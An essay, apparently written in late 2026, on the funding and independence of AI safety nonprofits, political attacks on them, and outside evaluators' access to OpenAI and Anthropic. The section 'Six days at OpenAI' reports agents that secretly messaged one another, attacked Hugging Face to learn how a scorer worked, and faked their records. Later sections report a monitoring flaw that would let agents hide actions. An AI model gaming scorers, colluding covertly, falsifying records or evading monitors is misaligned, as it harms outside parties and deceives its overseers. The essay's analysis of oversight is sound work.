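Donors could reduce their influence without giving less. They could sell their AI shares early and put the money into ordinary investments, so that their grants no longer depended on one company's success. They could also pay nonprofits several years in advance, with no right to cancel if a report embarrasses a company. Coefficient's grants to Redwood and Epoch already last two and three years respectively, but both organisations will eventually need to ask for more money.

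## Does attention bring AI safety nonprofits under investigation, or make them the overseers?

AI safety nonprofits rely on a few large donors, some with links to AI companies, and this gives their critics something to investigate. In September 2026 Trump administration officials and several news outlets attacked the donors and the movement behind them. But that year OpenAI and Anthropic also let some of these nonprofits inspect their laboratories. The US government likewise sometimes investigated people who warned about nuclear weapons and sometimes needed their help.

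### Edward Condon's loyalty file

The physicist Edward Condon advised Senator McMahon's committee during the fight over civilian control of atomic energy, and then ran the National Bureau of Standards. In 1947 J. Parnell Thomas, a Republican who had wanted the army to keep control, became chairman of the House Un-American Activities Committee. In a report published on 1 March 1948, the committee called Condon "one of the weakest links in our atomic security".

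The report quoted an FBI letter about Condon's contacts with an alleged spy, but left out the letter's statement that no evidence connected these contacts to spying. The committee also demanded the file from the Commerce Department's loyalty check, which had just cleared Condon. President Truman ordered officials not to give Congress such files, and they still refused to hand this one over after the House voted 300 to 29 to demand it.

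Condon asked for a chance to answer the charges in public, but the committee didn't hear him until 1952. Scientific societies defended him, and in July 1948 the Atomic Energy Commission confirmed his security clearance. Thomas went to prison for pocketing part of his employees' salaries. Condon, who was never charged with a crime, left the government in 1951 to direct research at Corning Glass Works. In 1954 the navy gave him a new clearance and suspended it within months. He needed it for Corning's military contracts, so when he gave up trying to get it back, he left the company.

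Fear of Soviet spies explains most of this, but Condon was also a well-known opponent of military control, which made him a more useful target than an obscure physicist with the same friends.

### Senator Dodd and SANE

The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), founded in 1957, campaigned against nuclear testing at a time when many Americans worried about radioactive fallout. In May 1960, days before a huge SANE rally at Madison Square Garden in New York, the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee subpoenaed the rally's main organiser, Henry Abrams. Thomas Dodd, the senator in charge, opposed a test ban. He wanted to know whether Abrams was a Communist, but Abrams refused to answer.

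Norman Cousins, SANE's co-chairman, knew Dodd personally. Cousins asked Abrams the same question in private and dismissed him when he wouldn't answer. After the rally, Dodd urged SANE to remove any Communists. Its board declared them unwelcome and told local chapters to accept this policy or lose their charters. Dodd's staff then subpoenaed more than two dozen New York members. Many New York chapters left or lost their charters, and several prominent supporters resigned, including the chemist Linus Pauling.

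Pauling was fighting the subcommittee himself. He had organised a petition against testing, signed by about 11,000 scientists, and Dodd ordered him to name the people who had collected the signatures. Pauling refused, although he could have gone to prison for contempt of Congress, and the subcommittee backed down. He had a Nobel Prize and the support of many newspapers, so his success doesn't show that Abrams could have refused as safely.

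SANE did much of the damage to itself by expelling people who had broken no law. Its leaders thought they had to do this to keep their influence, and they may have been right. In 1963, three years after investigating SANE, the government relied on one of the group's leaders, Cousins, to carry messages between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev and to help Kennedy win public support for the treaty that ended most nuclear tests.

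A modern nonprofit might not get the chance to refuse, because Congress can subpoena its bank instead. In 1970 the same subcommittee subpoenaed the bank records of the United States Servicemen's Fund, a nonprofit that supported antiwar soldiers. The Fund sued to stop the bank from complying, because the records would have revealed its donors. In 1975 the Supreme Court ruled that judges couldn't block the subpoena, because Congress was gathering information for a legitimate inquiry.

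### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI, not the government, sent the first important legal demands to AI safety nonprofits. Elon Musk had sued the company in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its charitable purpose, and in 2025 OpenAI used the lawsuit to subpoena groups that had criticised its plan to become a more ordinary business. In October 2025, Transformer's *A deal not worth making* reported that more nonprofits had received subpoenas than people had realised. NBC News counted at least seven.

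Encode, a small group, had campaigned for California's AI safety law. A sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, at his home. Calvin said OpenAI wanted his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. The Midas Project, a tiny watchdog group, had to respond to a demand for information about its funding and the people it had spoken to about OpenAI's plans. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said insurers then refused to cover the group.

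OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had filed a court brief supporting Musk, so it was reasonable to ask who was funding it. That was a fair question, since Musk had funded the Future of Life Institute, which had supported Encode. Both Encode and the Midas Project denied taking money from Musk. But OpenAI didn't need Encode's messages about a California bill to find out whether Musk was funding Encode.

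A company can't prosecute a nonprofit or take away its tax exemption, but a court can enforce the company's subpoenas. A group with a few employees can barely afford the lawyers needed to answer one.

### The campaign against effective altruism

According to Forlini, during the administration's September attacks the Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael called the movement's ideology "dangerous" and "pretty dystopian". Effective altruists are an easy political target. In a 2024 survey of them, 70% of respondents leaned left, 75% were white and the average age was about 32.

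Journalists investigated the funding at the same time. Fox News published *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push* (Mizell, 2026), which reported on critics who accused Moskovitz's network of running a coordinated campaign to frighten people about AI. Two days later the Washington Examiner published a similar investigation, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026).

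The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper that Peter Thiel co-founded, made the most detailed case. It traced the people behind three events that followed the Hugging Face break-in. On 28 July, about 1,300 employees of AI companies signed an open letter calling on the government to slow the automation of AI research. The nonprofits Encode and Guidelight AI Standards helped with the letter. In August, METR and Redwood Research published an investigation of the break-in. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he announced his resignation online, using an account less than a week old.

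The article points out that Encode and Redwood share donors, and that all three people who investigated the break-in had worked for effective altruist groups or groups with the same funders. One of them, Ajeya Cotra, used to work for Coefficient Giving, which funds Redwood. METR grew out of a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, who once lived and worked with Dario Amodei.

The critics' best argument, which doesn't require a conspiracy, is that a foundation that believes AI could destroy humanity will tend to fund people who agree, and those people will tend to hire and cite each other. A reader may then see an open letter, a technical report and a newspaper story as three independent warnings, when people from the same small circle had a part in all of them. If those people share a mistaken assumption, none of them is likely to notice it. The circle's links to Anthropic add to the problem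 when its members investigate OpenAI. Readers can't allow for any of this unless each group clearly discloses its ties.

In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. Horizon describes itself as nonpartisan, but a voter could reasonably object to a donor paying for staff who advise Congress on a subject the donor wants regulated.

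Supporters of these groups can answer that the field is small because few other people wanted to pay for it, so its experts inevitably know each other. They can also point out that the facts don't depend on who funded the report. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents attacked Hugging Face, and it let METR and Redwood investigate. It chose METR for more work in November, which would be odd if it thought METR was working for its main competitor.

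Parts of the Review's evidence are also weak. It repeatedly treats an account on the Effective Altruism Forum as a sign of membership, though anyone can open one. One of the connections it draws is through the Roots of Progress Institute, which promotes technological progress. Arranging an interview before an announcement is normal publicity and doesn't show that anyone planned the events that came before it.

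These answers are a better defense of the findings than of the field's independence. Agreement among METR, Redwood and Encode would be more convincing if they depended on different donors. Until then, they could at least list their major donors and relevant personal ties at the front of every report.

### Has any government opened an inquiry?

As of early December 2026, no congressional committee, prosecutor or regulator was publicly known to have opened a formal investigation into an AI safety nonprofit. A secret investigation could exist, since grand juries and tax auditors don't normally announce whom they are examining.

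Senator Ted Cruz came close to starting an investigation in November 2024, when he asked the attorney general whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit, should have registered as a foreign agent because of its work on American policy. Nothing public came of it. According to Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman’s Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI’s IPO*, the House Oversight Committee began an inquiry in May 2026 into conflicts of interest involving nonprofits, but its target was OpenAI, which started as a charity.

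Republican committees have been more interested in opponents of data centres. Three chairmen asked the FBI and the president's science advisers for evidence of foreign campaigns to "slow American AI progress", according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairmen Guthrie, Joyce, and Latta Request Investigation of Foreign Adversaries’ Efforts*. Their concern was data centre construction, but the same words could describe a nonprofit that has a foreign donor and wants a pause in AI research.

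A congressional inquiry into unrelated groups shows what an AI safety nonprofit could face. Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman who moved to Shanghai, funds left-wing groups. The House Ways and Means Committee suspects that some of them serve China's interests and asked those groups for documents. The People's Forum and two others refused, and the committee subpoenaed them in July 2026, according to *Congress Follows the Money Behind Anti-Data Center Push* (2026) from RedState, a strongly pro-Trump site. A committee can also subpoena people to answer its lawyers' questions under oath in a deposition. Anyone who ignores a subpoena risks prosecution for contempt.

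In September the chairmen of two House committees asked the Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to investigate, and one chairman said the groups should lose their tax exemptions for any violations. A federal grand jury was already examining whether Singham had broken laws on foreign agents and taxes, according to CBS News' *Husband of Code Pink founder being investigated*. Prosecutors had not charged him at the time.

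The Democrats' victory in November makes a congressional inquiry into AI safety nonprofits less likely, because Republican chairmen lose their subpoena power in January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Congressional Investigations Quarterly* (2026) predicts that Democrats will concentrate on companies' dealings with the Trump administration, and some of the Democrats' recent inquiries were about military uses of AI. But the administration will still control the Justice Department and the IRS.

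So far the attacks on AI safety nonprofits have been much milder than what happened to Condon or SANE. One reason may be a lack of evidence that any of them broke the law. Officials may also have hesitated to investigate groups that AI companies were inviting into their offices.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI said in November 2025 that outside groups had tested its models before release since GPT-4. Such groups usually measured what a model could do and had little chance to examine how the company behaved, though some saw more. In 2025, for example, Anthropic let METR interview employees and read a draft internal review and an unredacted report on the risk that Anthropic's models would sabotage the company's work.

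The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in was more ambitious. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices between 29 July and 16 August. They had planned to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers and obtained about 1,300 transcripts, each recording the actions and reasoning of one AI agent.

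OpenAI had been testing whether its agents could exploit known flaws in software. Some tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents that couldn't solve them looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they discovered they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Many of the agents already knew how to produce the secret text that would prove they had succeeded, but they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. OpenAI hadn't set up the scorer to check their transcripts. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, apparently to find out how the scorer worked. The agents also learned to fake parts of their records, and the investigators found at least small tests of this in roughly 7% of the transcripts.

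Outsiders could not have discovered most of this without OpenAI's help, but the company decided much of what they could investigate. It set the dates to be covered, and both sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The agreement excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, and the quality of OpenAI's internal investigation. It also excluded the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems, which continued after the period under review. The investigators couldn't run the main model involved because OpenAI had blocked access to it.

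The records were so long that the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which the investigators described as often unreliable. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the incident. The investigators tried to check the agents' work by hand but found this difficult. There is no evidence that the agents protected other copies of the model, but ideally an investigation of an AI system would not depend on that system.

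METR took no payment from OpenAI, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI could remove any information that wasn't already public. It let the investigators publish only thirty quotes from the agents' original reasoning, compared with over a hundred in their private report. In return, the investigators could say whether OpenAI had removed anything important without the text acknowledging it, and they wrote that it hadn't.

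These terms were better than those METR had accepted in June, when its public report on GPT-5.6 Sol needed OpenAI's approval, as its GPT-5 report had (METR (2026)). But in a footnote to the August report, METR said its staff had worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this had affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They stood by their conclusions. A ban on payments can't solve this problem, because METR needs the companies' goodwill to do its work.

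METR has since argued that independent researchers should lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and should be able to run the models involved and study their training data. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results.

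No AI safety nonprofit has powers like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates American plane crashes. The board can demand records and inspect wreckage without the airline's permission, and it decides what to publish. The manufacturer usually helps with the technical work but can't choose which questions the board investigates.

### Employees without Slack

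On 12 September Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company and can see much of what its employees see. The same day, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised evaluators "employee-like access". The accident alone had led to a short investigation in July, but the promise of permanent access came during the public alarm of September.

Both companies then tried to keep a lot of control over what the evaluators could publish, according to Reuters. They had good reason to worry that an evaluator who sees several companies' secrets could take them to a competitor. But information that would help a competitor can also be needed to judge whether a model is dangerous.

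Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment staff. They did not get access to customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can publicly object to them without revealing the redacted information.

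Other evaluators get much less access. Anthropic has created three levels, and evaluators on the lowest need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, started at that level by reviewing one chapter of a risk report.

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November with four evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the evaluators would receive some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, including unreleased models, source code and training data. The same week, California sued OpenAI over 80 alleged incidents of lost control, including the break-in.

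This was much less than Altman had promised. None of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If another employee contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance, which would probably deter someone who wanted to report a problem quietly.

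The agreements also limit what evaluators can examine, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR had proposed a broader survey, but it will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions. None of the four evaluators was asked to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so it resembles a contractor more than an inspector.

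| Evaluator | What it could see | What it could publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood, on the break-in | Transcripts, messages and nine researchers, but not the main model | A full report after OpenAI's redactions |
| METR and Redwood, on OpenAI's monitoring system | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | A broad summary |
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's risk staff can see | Its findings, after narrow redactions it can challenge |
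| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material for one chapter of a risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and approved employees | Two reports after redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models and OpenAI's tests of their behaviour | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |

The public may not see everything that outside evaluators find. Between 21 July and 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood examined the software that monitors OpenAI's agents. They found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the software, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a summary in October, and the evaluators couldn't disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI said it had fixed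 the flaws in the safeguards it uses, but the evaluators hadn't checked the fixes.

Apollo's terms are more open. OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions weaken its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

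OpenAI had also dismissed three safety researchers before it announced the programme. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for the break-in investigators. The company's stated reason, according to thezvi, was inappropriately sharing information with outside safety researchers. All three said that the programme fell short of Altman's promise. Outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair, but other employees now have a reason to be careful about what they tell an evaluator. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep a pause on OpenAI's models until independent oversight existed.

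OpenAI replied to its critics that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. The last claim is plausible, since the first agreements are short trials and OpenAI plans a longer one with Transluce in early 2027. But Anthropic had given METR much broader access a month earlier, so a lack of standards doesn't explain why OpenAI offered so little.

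### Does the law require an auditor?

American law gives outside evaluators very little authority. Under California's 2025 law, the largest developers must explain how they use outside evaluators to assess catastrophic risks and disclose how involved those evaluators were in assessing each new model. A developer could comply by disclosing that it had used none. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed.

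Illinois's laws on AI therapists and hiring give auditors no role. A 2025 bill there, the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act, proposed requiring large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own safety rules. European rules are stronger than California's. The EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, generally calls for independent evaluation of the most capable models.

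OpenAI presents its work with four evaluators as part of keeping its promises under the voluntary White House accord. The accord doesn't require auditors to be nonprofits. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI company owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Large consulting and accounting firms could eventually take over much of this work because they have more staff and already know how to audit companies, though they also have more business to lose by offending the companies they audit.

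Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched a nonprofit called AVERI in January 2026 to develop standards for AI audits. Its first framework defined four levels of assurance, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The lowest is a limited check over a fixed period, and the highest is continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. A common scale would at least make it harder for a company to call a six-week review of selected tests a full audit.

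### Who should choose the evaluator?

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, so even an evaluator that accepts no fee knows the company can pick another next time. Donors fund METR's work, which avoids the conflict of interest in taking the companies' money, but critics can still object that the donors have their own opinions about AI.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that changing this arrangement can make a large difference. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported levels just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year trial with several hundred factories. In one group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a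 fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. They later paid the auditors more for accurate reports. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

The trial changed several things at once, so it doesn't show that central payment would be enough on its own. Measuring smoke twice is also much easier than repeating an investigation of 1,200 AI agents. And random assignment works best with many qualified auditors, but only a few groups can currently investigate a frontier developer.

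But governments could copy parts of it now. A law could require each large developer to pay into a common fund, let a public body choose the evaluators, and have a second group repeat some of their work. Developers could not then replace an evaluator they disliked, and the nonprofits would rely less on a few donors and more on whoever controlled the public body. An administration that campaigns against effective altruism could exclude METR and Redwood.
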